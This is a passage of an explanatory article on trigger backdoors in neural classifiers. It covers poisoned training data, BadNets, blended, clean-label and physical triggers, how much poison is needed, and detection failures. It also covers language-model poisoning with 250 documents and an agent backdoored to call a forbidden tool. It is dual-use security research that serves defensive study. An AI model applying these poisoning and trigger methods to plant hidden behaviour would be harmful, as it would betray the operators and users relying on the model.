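# Trigger backdoors in neural classifiers: who can plant them and why they are hard to detect

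## What a trigger backdoor is and why it violates integrity

A trigger backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained classifier. On ordinary inputs the classifier behaves as its owner expects. When an input carries a secret pattern, the trigger, the classifier outputs a class that an attacker picked in advance. A road-sign reader with a backdoor might get every sign right for months, and then read a stop sign as a speed limit because somebody put a particular sticker on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a sign reader in *BadNets*, one of the first papers on the subject. Most of the published work concerns images, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists backdoors in speech, text and malware classifiers.

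### How a classifier works

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier the input is a long list of pixel values. A neural network does the job in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds offsets (biases), and passes every result through a simple non-linear function $\phi$, so that layer $i$ turns the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ into

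$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The vector $a_i$ of the layer's activations is the network's representation of the input at that depth. The final layer produces one score per class, and the network assigns the label with the highest score. Representations matter for backdoors because two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same representation deep in the network. Many detection methods work on representations instead of pixels.

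The trainer normally collects labeled examples, picks a loss function that measures how far the network's output is from the right label, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the total loss over the training set is small. The trainer or the customer then counts how many held-out examples the network labels correctly. Then, at test time (also called deployment or inference), the weights stay fixed while the network labels new inputs.

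### Two conditions and two numbers

Write $f$ for the backdoored classifier, $T$ for the function that adds the trigger to an input, and $t$ for the target class, the one the attacker wants. The backdoor then amounts to two conditions:

1. $f(x)$ is the correct label on ordinary inputs $x$, about as often as it would be for a clean model.
2. $f(T(x)) = t$ for almost any $x$.

For a patch in the corner of a picture, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) uses $T(x) = (1-m)x + m\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones that marks which pixels the pattern overwrites. But $T$ can be any transformation. Attackers have blended a faint image into the whole picture, warped the picture slightly, or had a person put on sunglasses. Gu and colleagues also allow the output to depend on the input, so an attacker could swap two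 labels whenever the trigger is present, or aim for any wrong answer. A single target class is the usual case and the simplest to reason about.

Each condition has its own measurement. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to $t$. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, require a backdoored model to have clean accuracy close to that of a clean model and a high attack success rate. *BridgeHammer* (2026), on planting backdoors through faults in a computer's memory, describes success in the same terms.

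The exclusion in "from other classes" matters, though *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its formula. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and a clean model ignores the trigger completely. About a tenth of the stamped images belong to class $t$, so the model will assign about a tenth of them to it. Without the exclusion, its attack success rate will be roughly 10% even though it has no backdoor.

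### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A customer has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and is considering three models. The first is clean and scores 95.0%. The second has a backdoor with an attack success rate of 99% and scores 94.8%. The third scores 60% because of an availability attack, which lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. As Gu and colleagues assume in their analysis, the customer accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a threshold she fixed beforehand, in this case 94%.

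| Model | Correct on 10,000 ordinary images | Clean accuracy | Triggered images assigned to $t$, out of 9,000 | Attack success rate | Accepted at 94%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,500 | 95.0% | about 50 | about 0.6% | yes |
| Backdoored | 9,480 | 94.8% | 8,910 | 99% | yes |
| Availability attack | 6,000 | 60.0% | about 400 | about 4.4% | no |

(The 9,000 triggered images are the test images from the nine classes other than $t$, with the trigger added. For the clean and the degraded model the table assumes that the trigger has no effect and that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes.)

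The accuracy test reveals the availability attack immediately but misses the backdoor. The backdoored model gets only 20 more of the 10,000 test images wrong than the clean one, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. An accuracy near 95% on that many images has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, so a different sample of test images could easily have moved either score by as much as the gap. In practice the customer has even less to go on, because she has only the delivered model and no clean version to compare it with.

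The attack success rate column would reveal the backdoor, but she cannot compute those values without $T$, which the attacker keeps secret.

### Availability, integrity and privacy

Security engineers sort attacks by the property of a system that they damage, and for predictive systems such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues use three: availability, privacy and integrity. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. A privacy attack extracts confidential information, such as facts about the training data or the model's weights. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system perform against its intended purpose and give predictions that "align with the adversary's objective".

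The 60% model in the example is an availability case. Its customers lose a usable service, and its mistakes are scattered over all the classes and benefit no one in particular. The backdoored model still serves its customers well and leaks nothing, but the attacker can get a chosen answer on a chosen input, which fits the definition of an integrity violation.

The distinction between integrity and availability is much older than backdoors in neural networks. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), which extends a preliminary version from 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, whether the attack violates integrity or availability, and whether it targets a particular input or a broad class of inputs. They were thinking of spam filters and intrusion detectors, which sort inputs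 into harmful and benign. For such systems, an integrity attack produces false negatives, so that hostile inputs get through, and an availability attack usually produces false positives, so that legitimate inputs are turned away.

This distinction works for two classes but not for ten. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit, the error is not clearly a false positive or a false negative. Barreno and colleagues called the extension to more classes "not straightforward" and left it for later. The NIST definition avoids the problem because it depends on whose purpose a prediction serves, not on the direction of the error.

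The two schemes can disagree even about a two-class model. Suppose a malware detector has a backdoor whose target class is "benign". The attacker adds the trigger to a virus and the detector lets it through, which is an integrity violation under both schemes. Now suppose the target class is "malicious", and the attacker gets the trigger into a competitor's software so that the detector blocks it. Barreno and colleagues would probably have classified this false positive as an availability violation (one of their examples is a merchant who wants a filter to block traffic to a rival's shop). On a plain reading of the NIST definition, it is an integrity violation, because the detector gives the output the attacker chose.

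### Two senses of integrity

A model's "integrity" can mean that nobody tampered with it or with the data or code that produced it. It can also mean that the model's predictions do not serve an attacker, which is closer to the NIST definition. The difference matters when someone claims to have checked a model's integrity. A software engineer who verifies a file's checksum, for example, is testing integrity in the first sense.

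Tampering with a model and making its predictions serve an attacker can each occur without the other. In an adversarial example, an attacker makes a small, carefully computed change to an input so that an untampered model gets it wrong. A backdoored model has been tampered with, but it has done no harm if its trigger has never appeared. A complete backdoor attack involves both, often at different times. The attacker tampers with the model before or during its service, and the bad predictions begin with the first triggered input.

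Checking the trained model is also difficult. A checksum compares a file with a reference copy, but if an attacker poisoned the training data by inserting or altering examples, the reference copy contains the backdoor too, even if an honest trainer used untampered code. An attacker can also change the model after the check. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights in the memory of the machine that is running it. The file on disk can stay the same, so an inspection before deployment would miss the change.

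### Backdoors and their neighbours

Three other attacks resemble backdoors in one respect or another.

| Attack | What the attacker changes in the model or its training | What the attacker changes at test time | Which inputs go wrong | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger backdoor | data, code or weights | adds the trigger | any input with the trigger | little or none |
| Adversarial example | nothing | adds a computed perturbation | the perturbed inputs | none |
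| Targeted poisoning | usually data | nothing | a few inputs selected in advance | little or none |
| Availability poisoning | data or weights | nothing | inputs of every kind | large drop |

Backdoors are most often confused with adversarial examples, because in both cases someone alters an input and the model gives a wrong answer. The two are better distinguished by where the weakness came from. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to work and accept whatever it looks like. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and then arranges for the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be inconspicuous. The number of inputs affected is a less reliable distinction. A trigger works on many inputs and an adversarial perturbation often works on only one, but researchers have also found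 universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool an untampered model on many different images.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that backdoors would remain a threat even if someone eliminated adversarial examples. Neural networks are designed to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them, so a network that reacts strongly to a small yellow square has not malfunctioned in any technical sense. A defence that smooths away fragile responses would not obviously remove a robust one.

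In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misclassifies a few specific inputs, such as one photograph of one person. The attacker doesn't need to alter those inputs afterward, because the trained model already mislabels them. However, the attacker has to know the inputs when poisoning the data.

Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring standard performance metrics will usually expose availability poisoning, because the attack lowers those metrics sharply. Damage to a single class can also be detectable. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which many users contribute data to one model. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one class with 99% success. The model misclassified ordinary images of that class, with no trigger required, so Gu and colleagues expected a validation set to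 reveal the problem. A backdoor can have the same success rate and still pass validation, because its errors occur only when the input contains a trigger pattern that is absent from the validation set.

### Does a backdoor need control of both training and test data?

Vassilev and colleagues remark that, of all the attacks in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the testing data. In their list of attacker capabilities, an attacker may be able to change training data, model parameters, test inputs or source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Adversarial examples require access only to test inputs, and targeted poisoning only to training data. The classic backdoor requires both because the attacker puts the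 trigger into some training examples so that the model learns it, and later puts it into the inputs they want misclassified.

This is right about backdoor poisoning but too strong as a claim about backdoors in general. The clearest counterexample is the attack by Hong and colleagues, in which the attacker directly edits the weights of a trained network. Some neurons in such a network contribute little to its normal output, and the attacker can strengthen a path through them from the trigger to the target class. This requires none of the training data, only a few similar samples. On four image datasets and four network architectures, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by up to about three percentage points. A three-point drop would be enough to fail the invented customer's test above, so the first condition does constrain the attacker. Hong and colleagues conclude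 that the goal of planting a backdoor should be distinguished from the method of poisoning.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without altering the model file, by flipping bits of the model in memory. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, report that flipping one bit in a full-precision model is enough to create a working backdoor. Roy and colleagues dispute how dependable this is. They object that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that the vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip, and that hammering also flips unintended bits. In their view, the earlier results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device. Their own method starts from a map of which bits will flip on a given chip, and on three chips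 it reached an attack success rate close to 90% with accuracy above 83%. However, they have a competing method to promote, and they tested two fairly small networks on one dataset, so their results are weak evidence about large models. The exact rates hardly matter for the NIST remark, because both attacks work on a model whose training the attacker never touched.

"Training data" in the remark should be widened to any means of changing the model. A few lines later in the same NIST text, Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers can produce backdoors by modifying a model's parameters, and elsewhere they write that attackers can also do so through control of the source code.

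The remark is more accurate about testing data, since in all of these cases the backdoor has no effect until a triggered input reaches the model. But "testing data control" suggests more power than an attacker needs. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a person can wear sunglasses in front of the camera without touching the data feed. It would be more accurate to say that a backdoor attack needs some influence over both the model and its inputs. That still separates it from adversarial examples, which need only influence over the inputs, and from targeted poisoning, which needs only influence over the model.

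### A small set of samples, or any input at all

The NIST taxonomy seems at first to contradict itself about how many samples a backdoor affects. Vassilev and colleagues write that targeted and backdoor poisoning cause integrity violations on "a small set of target samples", but a few pages later they explain that a backdoored classifier will misclassify any image that includes the trigger. Condition 2 above is just as broad, since it requires $f(T(x)) = t$ for almost any $x$.

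The two statements are compatible because they concern different probabilities. For an input $x$ drawn at random from ordinary use, the probability that $x$ already contains the trigger is close to zero, but the probability that $f(T(x)) = t$, meaning that the model outputs the target class once the trigger is added to $x$, is close to one. In the worked example, none of the 10,000 test images carries the trigger, yet the model assigns 8,910 of the 9,000 images from other classes to the target class once someone stamps them with it. The affected set is therefore a small share of the inputs that occur in ordinary use, but an attacker can turn nearly any input into a member of it.

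The attacker has to choose a trigger that rarely appears in normal operation. The glossary in the NIST taxonomy makes this a requirement, because a common trigger would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. For a dataset of photographed house numbers, Hong and colleagues had planned to use a white square in the lower right corner, but they switched to a blue one because that corner was already white in some of the photographs.

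Targeted poisoning also affects few samples, but the attacker has to choose them before training. With a backdoor, the attacker can target new inputs by adding the trigger to them, for as long as the model is in use.

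## How a network learns a trigger from poisoned data

Most attackers in the research literature plant a backdoor through the training data. They add examples that follow a hidden rule, and the ordinary training algorithm finds weights that reproduce it, so nobody has to write the rule as code or set the weights by hand.

### The poisoned training objective

Suppose a training set contains $n$ clean examples, each a picture $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The attacker adds $m$ pictures $x'_j$ that show all sorts of things but carry the trigger, and labels every one of them $t$, the target class. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss as small as possible. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write that total as two sums:

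$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example, and $m/(n+m)$ is the poisoning rate. An honest trainer using the usual routine minimises the whole expression without knowing that it includes the second sum.

Reducing one sum hardly interferes with reducing the other. The poisoned pictures come from many classes but share the label $t$, so their ordinary content doesn't help the network predict it. The trigger predicts $t$ perfectly, because every training picture that contains the trigger has that label. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so a rule about it doesn't increase the first sum.

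A little calculus shows the same thing. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. (The network gets its probabilities by exponentiating each class's score and dividing by the total.) Let $z$ be 1 if a picture contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the score of class $t$ includes a term $bz$, so that $b$ is the weight on the trigger. For an example labelled $t$,

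$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = -(1-p_t)\,z.$$

On a clean example, $z=0$, so the derivative is zero and the example does not directly change $b$. On a poisoned example, training raises $b$ in proportion to $1-p_t$. If the picture shows a stop sign and the label is "speed limit", $p_t$ starts close to zero and $b$ rises quickly. It rises more slowly once the network confidently predicts $t$.

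A real network must learn to detect the trigger from pixels, because it has no ready-made switch $z$. Any clean picture that contains something similar to the trigger will reduce $b$. In practice, training can still make both sums small. When Wenger and colleagues trained a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, its clean loss closely followed that of a model without a backdoor. Every learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave a low clean loss also embedded the backdoor.

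### Why the rule works on inputs the network has never seen

A linear classifier is the easiest case. It computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels, so adding a fixed pattern to a picture changes each score by a fixed amount, whatever else the picture shows.

Take invented numbers. On clean pictures the true class $y$ has the highest score and leads the target class $t$ by at most 8 units. After training on poisoned data, the trigger adds 12 units to the score of $t$ and leaves the others alone. Then for every picture

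$$s_t(T(x)) - s_y(T(x)) = \big[s_t(x) - s_y(x)\big] + 12 \ \ge\ -8 + 12 = 4.$$

So when the trigger is present, the target class scores at least 4 units higher than any other class, on both training pictures and new ones. For example, a clear stop sign without the trigger might score 9 for "stop", 3 for "warning" and 1 for "speed limit", which gives "speed limit" a probability of about 0.03%. Adding the trigger raises the "speed limit" score to 13 and its probability to about 98%.

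*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or in a network built from ReLUs, a common kind of non-linear unit. The linear proof is by contradiction. If the trained classifier did not fit the poisoned example by a set margin, that example would still be changing the weights, so training could not have reached its optimum. The example's signal has to be strong enough, though, and a photograph limits that strength because its pixels have a maximum brightness.

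In a deep network, the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the image, so it may fail to change the prediction for some inputs. Attack success rates are therefore often high but below 100%.

### BadNets

Gu and colleagues first imagined an attacker who could choose the network's architecture. This attacker would build one network to do the real task and another to detect the trigger, then add a final stage that outputs the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. But the customer normally specifies the architecture, so Gu and colleagues asked whether one standard network could do the work of all three parts.

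BadNets first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a small network that reads them with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits $(i, j)$, a network learned to read a triggered $i$ as $j$. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to get the attacker's label. Another network learned the more complicated rule of reading every triggered digit as the next one up, which worked on over 99% of triggered images.

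The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American roads and a network that finds signs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, in the same order, compared with 90.0% for the clean network.

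Those averages don't show how much accuracy fell on clean speed-limit signs. With the bomb trigger, it fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer who checked each class separately would probably notice. With the yellow square, it fell by about five points.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow squares in its training images had all been added by software, so this one photograph suggests that a trigger learned from edited images can also work as a physical object.

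BadNets found three groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into them, then retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. With the weights unchanged, the Swedish network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs. With the weights multiplied by 20, the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%. The network's response to the trigger did run through those neurons, though amplifying them also reduced its accuracy on clean signs.

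In this study, the attacker trains the network. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the poisoned network would converge, and someone who only contributes data can't change those settings.

### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training images and can only add a small number of examples to the training set. They attacked a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

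Their best-known trigger is a whole image $k$ mixed faintly into the photograph:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

Chen and colleagues used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured noise as the trigger pattern $k$. The attacker can keep the blend ratio $\alpha$ low in the poisoned training pictures, which somebody may look at, and raise it when using the trigger. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

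| Pattern | $\alpha$ in training | Poisoned images | Success at $\alpha=0.1$ | at $\alpha=0.2$ | at $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | not reported |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The linear model predicts this steep rise from left to right. Blending adds $\alpha$ times the pattern's score and multiplies the face's score by $1-\alpha$. If the unblended face contributes 8 units in favour of its true owner, the full-strength pattern must contribute more than 72 units in favour of the target at $\alpha=0.1$, more than 32 at 0.2, and more than 8 at 0.5.

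Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all four settings, compared with 97.83% for the clean model. The lowest clean accuracy in the whole experiment was 95.59%, with 1,154 poisoned images containing a faint Hello Kitty. The 115 poisoned images made up about 0.02% of the data.

Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. When they blended the glasses in faintly for training, the sunglasses still worked with 57 images, but a black-framed pair needed about ten times as many, possibly because it covers less of the face. In all their tests, patterns and glasses other than those used to poison the network had a success rate of 0%.

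### Poisoned examples with correct labels

All of these attacks add pictures with the wrong label to the training set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that the labels are often blatantly wrong, so anyone who reviews the data by hand may become suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues add that mislabelled poison is often the easiest kind for automated filters to catch, too.

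A clean-label attack avoids the clue by adding the trigger only to pictures that really belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. However, the network can then predict the label without the trigger. In the derivative above, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to $1-p_t \approx 1$. A real speed-limit sign that the network already recognises with 98% probability raises it in proportion to 0.02, a fiftieth as much. The trigger also never has to outweigh contrary evidence during training, so its weight may settle at, for example, 2 units when more than 8 are needed to make the network misclassify a clear stop sign.

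Turner and colleagues get around this by altering target-class images, with adversarial perturbations or a generative model, so that a person still sees the right object but the image is harder for the network to classify. The trigger is then easier to learn. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes another approach, in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker adjusts target-class images until their representations resemble those of triggered images, and the network then treats the two alike.

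These attacks are usually still weaker. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes earlier ones as needing higher poisoning rates and having lower success rates. The attacker can also poison only a limited share of the data, because every poisoned picture has to come from one class. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of backdoor defences, ran into this limit with CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, where an entire class is only 1% of the data.

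*Narcissus* (2022) is the main exception to the pattern that attacks with correct labels, called clean-label attacks, need many poisoned examples. Its attack poisons 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 pictures in a set of 50,000. The attacker needs to know only some representative examples of the target class, but has to design the trigger carefully.

How much data an attacker must poison also depends on the dataset. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) measured one clean-label attack on three text datasets. The attack's success rate was close to 100% on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1 or 2%, but only about 60% on hate speech at a rate of 10%.

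### What different triggers look like to an inspector

The simplest kind of trigger is a patch, such as the yellow square. The attacker adds the same pixels to every poisoned picture, often in the same place. A person can see the patch but may mistake it for a sticker or a blemish. A program can search the training set for repeated pixels.

A blended trigger spreads over the whole picture, and its visibility depends on the pattern as well as on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the Hello Kitty pattern shows up like a watermark, while the random noise is still hard to notice. Simple statistical filters may also miss poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues measured how far each training image lay from the average image and discarded the most distant 5%. This removed none of the poisoned examples from the two attacks they tested, one of which used faintly blended glasses.

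In a warping attack, the attacker bends a picture very slightly, moving pixels instead of painting a pattern over them, so the change in pixel values differs from picture to picture. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers, describes how one such attack, WaNet, trains its network. A tenth of the training images get the secret warp and the target label. Another fifth get the warp plus random noise and keep their correct labels, presumably so that the network learns to respond to the exact warp and not to any distortion. This method assumes that the attacker controls training.

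Other triggers are designed to vary with the input. In an attack called SSBA, a second neural network hides a short string of the attacker's choice in each picture as a faint disturbance that differs from picture to picture. A program that looks for one repeated pattern won't find the trigger, and the picture looks ordinary to a person.

A wrong label can expose a poisoned image even when the trigger is invisible. For example, a reviewer who checks whether labels match their pictures can catch a warped stop sign labelled "speed limit" without noticing the warp. An invisible trigger is therefore most useful to an attacker when the labels are also correct or when nobody checks them.

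Physical triggers such as sunglasses are hard to detect because the photograph contains no trace of digital editing and many innocent people wear them. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) argues that attackers who want to avoid suspicion will be drawn to such accessories. This preference also narrows the search, and the paper proposes that defenders test a list of common accessories, such as hats, wigs and beards.

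### Physical objects in face recognition

Chen and colleagues ran a small test with real glasses. Five friends posed in each of two pairs, from five angles. With 40 poisoned examples in the training data, 20 of them real photographs, two of the friends could impersonate the target every time by wearing the sunglasses. The other three did not succeed every time, even with 200 poisoned examples.

Wenger and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and the rest with one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary face tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then retrained the last layers of three networks already trained to recognise faces (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) on a mixture of clean and poisoned photographs, with each volunteer in turn as the target.

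At a poisoning rate of 25%, every trigger except the earrings succeeded at least 98% of the time on VGG16, and clean accuracy was at least 98%. The attack worked less well on the other networks than the paper's summary suggests. White tape succeeded only 81% of the time on DenseNet. The dots lowered clean accuracy on both DenseNet and ResNet50 to 90%, from 99 or 100% for clean models, and an accuracy test could well catch that drop.

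The earrings worked as a trigger only 69% of the time on VGG16 because of where people wear them. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99% to 81%. Maps of which parts of a picture most affect the network's decision showed that it relied on the middle of the face. A trigger can be perfectly predictive in the training data and still be hard to learn if it appears in a part of the picture that has little effect on the network's decision.

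Two further experiments restricted the attacker's data. In one, the attacker could contribute pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set, and the target was one of the other 65. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. In the other, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the object and used software to paste it into pictures. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated the resulting backdoors about as well as pasted ones did.

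Four published detection methods did badly against these triggers. One, which inspects the finished model, flagged 60% of the models with a dots backdoor but none of those with a tattoo or bandana backdoor. The other three look for individual poisoned or triggered pictures and found between 11% and 54% of them, depending on the method and the object. This is partly because a face in a bandana activates many of the same neurons as an ordinary face, so the representations contain less evidence of the trigger.

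### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers mostly report the amount of poison as a rate. Abad and colleagues compared earlier image attacks and found rates from 0.5% to 50%. High rates are still in use. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a small white square at 5, 10 and 20%.

Some recent results suggest that about 1% is near the lowest poisoning rate that works. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined publicly available image classifiers that other researchers had poisoned at rates of 1, 5 and 10%. At 1%, some of them had attack success rates of only 40 to 70%, and lower poisoning rates generally fail in that collection. In *CIS-BA* (2025), where the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead in a video scene, attack success levels off above a poisoning rate of 0.9%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found a similar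 pattern in models that answer questions about images instead of classifying them. Image triggers that did poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

Yet Chen and colleagues succeeded with a poisoning rate of 0.02%. The trigger accounts for some of the variation in the rate needed. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers and found that trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. They also found that AlexNet, an older architecture, was harder to poison than the others they tried.

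The poisoning rate can also be misleading when datasets differ in size. Wenger and colleagues say that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25% of the data, but they trained on only about 430 clean photographs, so that means roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues used a similar number, 115, although their rate was about a thousand times lower. But 100 pictures isn't a universal threshold. A rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets used for the vision transformers, is 500 pictures, and that wasn't reliably enough.

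### Count or share: the evidence from language models

The clearest evidence that the count matters comes from language models. In a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

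The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the team retrained existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

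The toy derivative above is consistent with this. A clean example contributes nothing to the trigger's weight, so the total increase over one pass through the data depends on $m$ and not on $n$. But when Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor's attack success rate slowly declined.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. In its account of the project, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that the number can differ. It plants a backdoor in a language-model agent so that a trigger makes the agent call a software tool it shouldn't. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. The clean examples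 kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger.

None of this shows that a constant number of poisoned pictures is enough to backdoor an image classifier, whatever the size of its training set. Souly and colleagues trained no image models, and their main experiment measured success by how garbled the text became, not by how often a model chose a target class. Each poisoned document also gave the model much more to learn than a poisoned picture would. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), including hundreds of gibberish tokens to predict, whereas a picture has a single label. When Gu, Chen and Wenger and their colleagues varied the amount of poison, they added it to a clean set of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned pictures rose together and their effects can't be separated. Separating them would require keeping the same poisoned pictures while enlarging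 the clean set.

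## Who can plant a backdoor and who can use it

Anyone who supplies a classifier's data, weights, code or hardware may be able to plant a backdoor in it. These suppliers differ greatly in how much they control, how much they must know, and what the victim can still check.

They also differ in whether the victim can remove the backdoor by retraining the network. She can train it again from random weights on clean data, which erases everything stored in the old weights but takes as much computation as the original training. More often she fine-tunes it, continuing to train the existing weights on a modest amount of clean data.

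### Contributors of training data

The attacker with the least access can only contribute examples to a training set. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a way to find poisoned images, assumes that this attacker can alter some of the images they contribute, and sometimes the labels, but does not control the network or its training.

Such an attacker needs little knowledge, as Chen, Liu and colleagues showed with their blended triggers. Earlier proofs that one poisoned example can be enough assumed that the attacker knew every clean example in the dataset, but *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* drops that assumption.

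The tighter limit on a contributor is how much data they can poison, because poisoning too much may alert the people building the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this risk as the reason most research on attacks and defences uses poisoning rates of 5% or less. A malicious model builder doesn't face this risk and could poison all of the data.

The victim controls the architecture and the training and can inspect the entire dataset. But she doesn't know whether any examples are poisoned, how many, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. She can remove the backdoor by finding the poisoned examples and training from scratch without them, but training from scratch on the same data will plant it again.

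An attacker can contribute training data in several ways, because companies collect pictures from the open web, accept uploads from users and pay outside workers to label data. Souly and colleagues point out that language model developers often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, whose workforce an attacker could infiltrate.

### What it costs to poison a web-scale dataset

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's examples end up in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get them there and what it would cost.

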